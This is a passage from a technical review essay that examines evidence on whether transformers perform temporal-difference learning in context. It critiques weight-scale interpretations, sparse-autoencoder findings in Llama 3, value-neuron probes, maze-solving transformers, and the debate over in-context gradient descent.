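With an exponential kernel, the unit of $\alpha$ also depends on the temperature. If a state's feature vector has a squared length of 10, the same $\alpha$ moves the state's own estimate about 20 times as far at Button-Press's temperature as at the other domains' temperature. So the values of $\alpha$ for Button-Press and the other robot-arm domains would not be comparable even if He and colleagues had published them. The difference in temperature may also be why they trained $\alpha$ a hundred times more slowly for Button-Press, but they don't give a reason.

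A linear layer's step depends on whether the layer sums or averages over the transitions in the context. Context length also affects the step in the softmax experiment by Wang and colleagues, though less obviously. Softmax already normalises the attention weights, but the group kept the factor $1/n$ from the linear network. With 30 transitions in the context, the value matrix would have to be about 30 times as large as in *Beyond Linear Attention* to produce a similar step, so comparing the raw weights of the two networks would be misleading.

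The formula $\alpha = pa$ assumes that the upper-left block of $Q$ is a multiple of the identity. In general the block is $-C^\top$ for some matrix $C$, which acts as a preconditioner, and there is no single learning rate. Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean squares of 1 and 100, and next states are unrelated to present ones, so that $\hat A$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 100. A preconditioner with diagonal entries 1 and 0.01 reaches the fixed point in one step. The average of its diagonal is 0.505, about 25 times the largest stable step size for ordinary TD on these features, so treating that average as the learning rate would wrongly predict divergence. The eigenvalues of $C\hat A$ are the right quantities to check.

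A single learning rate describes the shared-weight networks that Wang and colleagues trained on symmetric random features. Training on natural features would probably lead to a preconditioner instead.

### The fading block in sequential networks

In the sequential networks of Wang and colleagues, each layer has its own $P$ and $Q$. They trained a three-layer version 30 times and averaged the matrices. The first layer closely matched the hand-written weights. The positive diagonal that multiplies the next state's features became fainter with each later layer. They speculate that the layers take on slightly different roles but together still implement batch TD.

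In the last layer, the block has no effect on the output, because the query column has no next state and nothing uses the context columns afterwards. Its scale in that layer is therefore not evidence that the network bootstraps less and less, or that its learning rate decays with depth.

One reason an irrelevant block fades instead of keeping its random starting values is that the weights are averaged over 30 runs. The entries start with random signs and a typical size of about 0.03, so their average would be close to zero even if training never changed them.

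The optimiser may be another reason. Wang and colleagues used Adam with a weight decay of $10^{-6}$, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The standard Adam in PyTorch, the library they used, adds this pull to the gradient and then divides the result by its typical size. For an entry with no other gradient, the division turns a negligible pull into updates of nearly normal size. An entry of 0.03 would then shrink almost to zero within a few hundred of the 1.3 million updates. This argument applies directly to a one-layer network, where the block's gradient is exactly zero. In the last layer of a deeper network, the gradient only becomes negligible once training has removed stray weights in earlier layers, because these can put nonzero values in the query's empty slots.

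The especially close match that Wang and colleagues single out in the final layer's $P$ is partly automatic. The top eight rows of $P$, which contain 72 of its 81 entries, write only to outputs that are never read, so those 72 entries can drop to zero for the same reasons as the unused block.

**The middle layer** is different, because the third layer uses the context columns that it updates. Let $\Delta_l$ be the correction that layer $l$ makes to the implicit weight vector, and let $\rho_l = b_l/a_l$ be the relative size of its next-state block. After $l$ layers, context column $k$ holds

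$$r_k + \gamma\, u_l^\top \phi_k' - w_l^\top \phi_k,$$

with

$$w_l = \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_l, \qquad u_l = \rho_1\Delta_1 + \dots + \rho_l\Delta_l.$$

If every $\rho$ is 1, $u_l$ equals $w_l$ and the column holds the ordinary TD error. The last layer's $\rho_3$ appears only in $u_3$, which the answer never uses. The middle layer's $\rho_2$ affects one later correction and the first layer's $\rho_1$ affects two. Removing the blocks one at a time from the two-state network, with a discount factor of 0.5 and a step size of 1, gives these final estimates:

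| Next-state block removed from | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 0.906 | 0.250 |
| Layer 3 | 0.906 | 0.250 |
| Layer 2 | 0.875 | 0.188 |
| Layer 1 | 0.875 | 0.063 |

The deeper the block, the less it affects the output, which fits the order of the fading. But this is not enough to explain why the middle block stayed faint, because Adam compensates for small gradients and training had more than a million updates to build the block up. The learned $\rho_2$ is probably below 1 because a smaller value gives better estimates on these tasks. With ten states and only four features, many states resemble each other by accident, and every round of bootstrapping spreads the resulting errors. Weakening a late round could limit that spread, though nobody has tested this explanation.

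Even so, a faint middle block does not mean that the network has stopped doing TD. If $\rho_1$ is 1, the weights that the third layer uses for its targets are

$$u_2 = w_1 + \rho_2\,(w_2 - w_1).$$

With $\rho_2 = 0$, the third layer would compare the newest estimates with targets based on slightly older ones. This is a known variant of TD. Deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari games, compute their targets from an outdated copy of the network to keep training stable. Intermediate values of $\rho_2$ mix the old and new weights. The drawback in a network this shallow is that, with separate features for each state, rewards two steps further on can reach the answer only if both of the first two layers have the block.

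Wang and colleagues' speculation about different roles is therefore plausible, but "batch TD(0)" is slightly too specific for the middle layer. Their comparison of outputs could hardly detect the difference, since in the example, removing the middle block still leaves a cosine similarity of 0.998 with ordinary TD. The plots could settle this better, because $\rho_2$ is a ratio within one matrix and the rescaling doesn't change it. However, they show $\rho_2$ only as a colour in a heat map and don't report a number.

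### When a weight scale becomes evidence

A network that repeats one layer should at least have a learning rate inside the stability limit if it is to keep improving when run deeper. Almost any small number meets this condition, and a sequential network does not need to meet it.

A more informative test uses the learning rate read from the weights to predict each layer's estimates. This avoids fitting the rate to the network's outputs, which would add an adjustable parameter. If the weights gave a rate of 0.8 but the outputs fitted a rate of 1.6, the mismatch would be evidence against the TD interpretation, even if each rate looked reasonable by itself.

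As with the other layer-wise tests, a match would add most for a trained softmax network without a matching construction.

**Rescaling one layer** would test cause and effect. Suppose a researcher doubles $P$ in the second layer of a three-layer sequential network and changes nothing else. If each layer performs a TD step, the second correction doubles. The third layer should then respond to the new TD errors. A network that had worked out all its corrections in advance would have no such response. The rivals in the two-state example make different predictions:

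| Method | Estimate for A, before and after | Estimate for B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TD | 0.906 → 1.063 | 0.250 → 0.375 |
| Residual gradient | 0.664 → 0.766 | −0.004 → 0.086 |
| Regression on immediate rewards | 0.875 → 1.000 | 0 → 0 |
| TD's corrections, fixed in advance | 0.906 → 1.156 | 0.250 → 0.375 |

The last row starts with the same estimates as TD, so comparing outputs on the unmodified network could not distinguish the two. They differ after the change because TD's third correction for A shrinks from 0.156 to 0.063, while the fixed correction stays the same. B's estimate doesn't distinguish them, because its third correction happens to be 0.125 either way. A researcher would need to choose states and contexts where the predictions differ clearly.

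As a control, the researcher can double $P$ and halve $Q$ in the same layer. This must leave every estimate unchanged, so any difference would mean the code has a mistake. In a softmax network, the researcher can instead rescale the value matrix and the query-key matrix separately. If the layer runs weighted softmax TD, rescaling the value matrix should scale the layer's whole correction, while rescaling the query-key matrix should only redistribute the correction among the transitions.

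None of the three groups reports such an intervention on a trained network. Wang and colleagues could try it most easily because their networks are so small. An even simpler first step would be to publish the matrices before rescaling them.

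## Evidence from models that were not built to show TD

The networks trained on Boyan's chain were tiny, and each column of their input held a complete transition. Language models instead receive actions and rewards as ordinary text, and they first learn only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD in one of these models, Meta's 80-layer Llama 3 70B.

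### TD errors in Llama 3

In the first of three tasks, Llama played a small text game. It chose left or right, saw an apple or an orange, chose again and received points. The first choice earned no points but determined which rewards were available next. Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven. It often found the best pair of choices, while the 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as chance.

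The group then tested which learning algorithm best predicted Llama's choices. Q-learning had a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better). A myopic version that values only the immediate reward scored 2,864. A model that predicts Llama will repeat its earlier choices scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing.

Q-learning's lead over the myopic model is narrow. It should come mainly from the first choice of each episode, which the myopic model can predict only at chance because that choice is never rewarded. Spread over the 2,300 first choices that Llama made itself, the lead amounts to giving Llama's actual choice a probability of about 53 percent instead of 50 percent.

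None of the three candidates plans ahead by looking up what followed each choice, and a planner that does might have fitted just as well. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) describes a stricter way to make such comparisons. The researchers first search for histories on which the candidate algorithms choose differently, and only then look at the transformer's choices. If the distance between every pair of candidates is more than twice the transformer's distance from one of them, that candidate is the unique closest match. They warn that even then, the method only picks the closest candidate on the list and does not identify a unique internal algorithm.

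So Demircan and colleagues also looked inside the model. Llama represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers, which its layers update in turn, and a single concept usually involves many of these numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild such lists from a few active features at a time, and these features are often easier to interpret. The group trained a separate autoencoder for every layer and every task, then looked for features whose activity rose and fell with the TD errors or value estimates of a Q-learning algorithm on the same events.

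In the second task, Llama predicted the next moves of Q-learning agents crossing a 5×5 grid, given their earlier moves. It did better when the text gave the true rewards than when it gave random ones. The third task had no rewards. Llama predicted the next word in a sequence produced by a random walk on a graph with three clusters of five nodes.

| Task | Correlation of the chosen features with the TD error | Effect of switching them off |
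|---|---|---|
| Two-choice game | 0.58 (one feature, layer 34) | Lower returns, and choices less like Q-learning's |
| Grid | At least 0.75 (four features, from layer 40 on) | Clearly worse predictions |
| Word graph | 0.60 (strongest feature in layer 64) | Accuracy fell from 24.3 to 18.9 percent, where 25 percent is the best possible |

In the first two tasks, the group also switched off features that hardly correlated with the TD error, and this did little harm to Llama's performance. The TD-like features therefore matter to performance, but it is less clear whether they work as TD errors. If one does, pushing it down should lower Llama's estimate for the choice it has just made and leave unrelated estimates unchanged. When the group held the layer-34 feature at −10, later features correlated less with the values and TD errors of Q-learning, but many kinds of damage would have that effect.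 A more informative test would be to push the feature down after one particular choice and check whether Llama then avoids that choice.

The word graph has a separate problem. The group used TD to learn the successor representation, a table of how often the walk will visit each node from the current one, with later visits counting less. Llama's features correlated more strongly with this table (up to 0.62) than with the immediate transition probabilities (up to 0.49), which the group took as a sign of TD learning.

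But the successor representation, unlike the transition probabilities, counts the present node as a visit. For a node in the interior of a cluster and the group's discount factor of 0.99, a feature that only registers that the latest word was "cake" has a correlation of about 0.59 with the exact successor representation and a slightly negative one with the transition probabilities. Simple word recognition could therefore explain much of the difference. The TD errors have the same weakness early in learning, because while the estimates are still near zero, the TD error is close to 1 for the present node and close to 0 for all others.

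### From token to token or from layer to layer

The TD in this study also differs from the TD in the proofs. The group's Q-learning algorithm makes one update for each new transition in the text, so learning progresses across tokens. Each update averages over the last four transitions in the game and over all earlier transitions in the other tasks. Wang and colleagues' construction has all the transitions from the start, and learning progresses across layers.

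In the two-state example, the TD error on leaving A was 1, 0.5, 0.313 and 0.219 at successive layers, always for the same transition in the same column. To find such a sequence in Llama, a researcher would have to follow one token's value estimate through the layers. Demircan and colleagues' correlations instead track a feature across tokens at a single layer, so a high correlation at layer 34 doesn't show that layer 35 performs another round of learning.

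Token-to-token TD errors don't even require TD learning. Suppose every episode leads from state S to state T without a reward and then ends with a reward of 6. One learner runs TD with a step size of 0.5 and no discounting. Another remembers all transitions and works out the exact values from memory, so the only reward that surprises it is the first. Each learner has two errors per episode, one on leaving S and one on leaving T:

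| Episode | Errors of the TD learner | Errors of the learner with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 3, 1.5 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | 2.25, 0.75 | 0, 0 |

The two series have a correlation of 0.79, although the second learner never makes a TD update. Llama's correlations in the game and the word graph are no higher than 0.79, so they can't rule out a direct solution. Comparing Llama with the errors of a learner like the second one would help.

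In the linear construction, setting all the stored TD errors to zero at one layer freezes the answer, because every later correction is a sum of those errors. In the word-graph task, the group switched off the strongest feature at one layer, and TD-like signals recovered quickly in the layers after it. This is a small piece of evidence against stored errors that later layers depend on. But the group removed only one feature, and a network that stores values and recomputes the errors could recover too.

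Features that track values became gradually stronger through Llama's layers. This may not be evidence of TD learning, because most deep networks improve with depth whatever they compute. Each layer also had its own autoencoder, which could explain some of the differences between layers.

### Expected success in reasoning models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value signals in language models, mostly while the models solved maths problems. In that setting, the value of a half-finished solution is the chance that the model will reach the right answer. They trained probes, small networks that read one layer's activations, to predict this value. Less than one percent of the layer's activations were enough to predict it, and they call these "value neurons".

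The probe's predictions are only modestly accurate when it is applied before the model starts to answer. Given one question that the model will get right and one that it will get wrong, the probe ranks them correctly 67 percent of the time, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Ranking by question length alone is correct 62 percent of the time, and on the smallest model it is more accurate than the probe on both benchmarks.

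To estimate TD errors, the group restarted the model several times after each paragraph of a solution and counted how often it succeeded. Since only the final answer earns a reward, the TD error is essentially the change in this success rate from one paragraph to the next. A second set of probes predicted these changes from "dopamine neurons", named after the brain cells that signal reward prediction errors. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.28, averaged over the layers, even though the group had kept only paragraphs that changed the success rate by more than 0.3.

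Such a weak signal can still be useful. When the group used the best layer's probe to choose among four possible continuations at each paragraph, accuracy on a set of maths problems averaged 72.3 percent over three models, compared with 66.1 percent with random choices.

When value neurons making up one percent of a single early layer were set to zero, a model's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 75.2 to 20.3 percent, averaged over four choices of layer. Setting random neurons to zero instead left accuracy at 74.6 percent. Removing the value neurons hardly changed answers to factual questions. Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, partly because the neurons they selected may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

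A base model's value neurons overlapped by 28 to 29 percent with those of each of two versions that had gone through reinforcement learning, compared with 0.5 percent expected by chance. Much of the signal therefore seems to exist before any reinforcement learning.

These models apparently track how well they are doing, but the study provides no evidence of TD learning in the forward pass. The group calculated the TD errors outside the model, from one paragraph to the next, and used TD learning only to train the value probes.

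### A network that solves mazes another way

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained an ordinary GPT-2-style transformer with three softmax layers. Its input was about as convenient for TD as Wang and colleagues' prompt, since each context token held a state, an action, the next state and the reward. It was trained to output the best action from the query state, so it could succeed without estimating a value.

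The tasks were a 5×5 grid with a hidden reward and a tree-shaped maze with 127 places. In each new environment, random vectors represented the places, so the network had to work out the layout from recorded exploration. On the grid, it performed almost perfectly after seeing the reward only once. Q-learning agents trained to convergence on the same records did considerably worse.

Two behaviours are hard to reconcile with TD on the observed transitions. On the grid, the network took shortcuts in more than 60 percent of tests, often through places that were not in the record. In the tree, the network had learned that moves can be reversed, so it could find its way back to the reward from places that the explorer had reached only after leaving it. Tabular Q-learning fails from these places, however many times the updates are repeated, because no observed transition leads from them towards the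 reward.

Fang and Rajan then looked for value estimates with linear decoders, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of the activations. On the grid, they could decode values well, but straight-line distance to the goal even better. In the tree, the decoded values were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the network through the maze.

The researchers also found no sign of step-by-step planning. Planning this way would require information about the transitions along the route, but the network still chose correctly when they blocked the query's attention to the places in between.

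In their alternative explanation for the grid, the first layers arrange the observed transitions into a two-dimensional map, the second layer computes the direction from the query state to the goal, and the network picks the action that moves in that direction. By the second layer, decoders could locate the query state to within about one cell. Blocking attention to transitions near the query or the goal in that layer hurt performance, but blocking it in the other two did not.

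In the tree, going up towards the root is nearly always correct. Only six places, all on the path from the root to the reward, require a left or right turn. The network appears to tag the transitions on this path before it processes the query. At the last layer it checks whether the query state appears in a tagged transition, and if not, it goes up. When the researchers let the query attend only to transitions that involved the query state, the network's choices stayed the same. When they also excluded the tagged transitions, its choices got worse.

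The tagging resembles TD in that information spreads from the reward to neighbouring transitions. But the tag is a yes-or-no label, not a discounted value, and the account does not require a prediction error.

Fang and Rajan's argument from the decoded values is weaker than their other evidence. Three rounds of TD with separate features for each state carry a reward back by at most three steps, so a three-layer network running TD would produce about the same range of two or three steps. If the range of the decoded values grew by one step with each added layer, TD would become a plausible explanation for the values near the reward, though the tags would still explain the choices better.

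The grid result also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that in-context TD did not appear when all tasks shared the same dynamics. Every grid in Fang and Rajan's training had the same layout, which a network can exploit far more efficiently than TD can.

### The dispute over gradient descent

Researchers have had a similar argument about whether language models learn from examples in the prompt by gradient descent. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that they do. Without the softmax, attention to the examples adds up to

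$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q,$$

where $q$ comes from the query and $k_i$ and $v_i$ come from example $i$. The sum in brackets is a matrix that multiplies the query, so one can read it as a change to a weight matrix. A gradient step on a linear model produces a sum of the same form.

Dai and colleagues then compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on real tasks and found that the two behaved similarly in several respects. However, they had fine-tuned only some of the weights, for one step, which already made fine-tuning more like in-context learning. Deutch and colleagues also found that untrained networks can reach comparable similarity scores without learning in context.

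By contrast, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same examples they used in its prompts. With eight examples, the fine-tuned model was only 36 to 49 percent accurate on four classification tasks. With 512 examples, it reached 65 to 75 percent, comparable to in-context learning with far fewer. They suggest that the examples in a prompt help the model recognise a task it already knows. In-context learning was also much more sensitive to the order of the examples than fine-tuning, even with optimisers that process the examples in sequence.

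These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the model itself. They are weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small model hidden in the activations, because nobody knows where in LLaMA such a model would be. Shen and colleagues tried the value matrices of a middle layer and a deep layer, and acknowledge that they could not search all the possibilities.

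They also compared LLaMA's weights with the hand-written ones of von Oswald and colleagues. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the hand-written key and query matrices would be zero, while LLaMA has far fewer entries near zero. This argument is less convincing because the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. A network that stored the same inputs in a rotated coordinate system could run the same algorithm with hardly any zeros in its weights. This is also true of TD. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the prompt fixes the coordinates, so checking for the predicted zeros is a fair test, but a language model learns its coordinates during training.

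### An identity that holds for every network

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that one can rewrite the effect of a prompt as a change in weights even with the softmax in place. In a transformer, the output of attention goes into a feed-forward block, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the output of attention for the query alone, and $a + \delta$ its output when the context is present. Leaving aside the connections that skip the attention layer, which the paper treats separately, the result is

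$$W(a+\delta) = \left(W + \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}\right) a,$$

provided that $a$ isn't zero. To check this, multiply out the right-hand side and use $a^\top a = \|a\|^2$. With single numbers, suppose that $W$ is 2, $a$ is 3 and the context raises the output of attention to 4. The block then computes 2 × 4 = 8. It would get the same result without the context if its weight were 8/3, since 8/3 × 3 = 8.

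Adding the context tokens one at a time gives a sequence of weight matrices under the formula, which Dherin and colleagues write as gradient descent. But they also point out that any sequence of matrices can be written that way. If the next change is $G$ and the learning rate is $h$, a gradient step on the loss $-\text{trace}(G^\top W)/h$ adds $G$ to $W$, so one can pick a loss to match each change after observing it.

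The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, which can't learn from its prompt in any useful sense. An observation supports the hypothesis that a network has learned an algorithm only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The identity holds in both cases, so it doesn't support the hypothesis.

The implied weight change also generally depends on the query, so the context doesn't yield one updated model that answers all queries. Dherin and colleagues say that the network never carries out the weight change and that the two computations only have the same output.

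The experiments, however, could have failed, so they do provide evidence about the network tested. In a transformer trained on regression, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning on the same examples, and the test error fell in a similar way. An untrained baseline would make the results easier to interpret.

The TD description can just as easily be made true by definition, by choosing the step size at each layer to fit a single state. The imaginary network adds a tenth of the exact values to its answer at every layer, so in the two-state example with a discount factor of 0.5, A's estimate rises by 0.133 per layer. This can be described as TD with a step size of 0.27 at the first layer and 0.30 at the second. The description is testable only if the same step size must also work for other states. Here it fails, because B's estimate rises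 by 0.067 at the first layer, where B's TD error is zero, and no step size can produce that.
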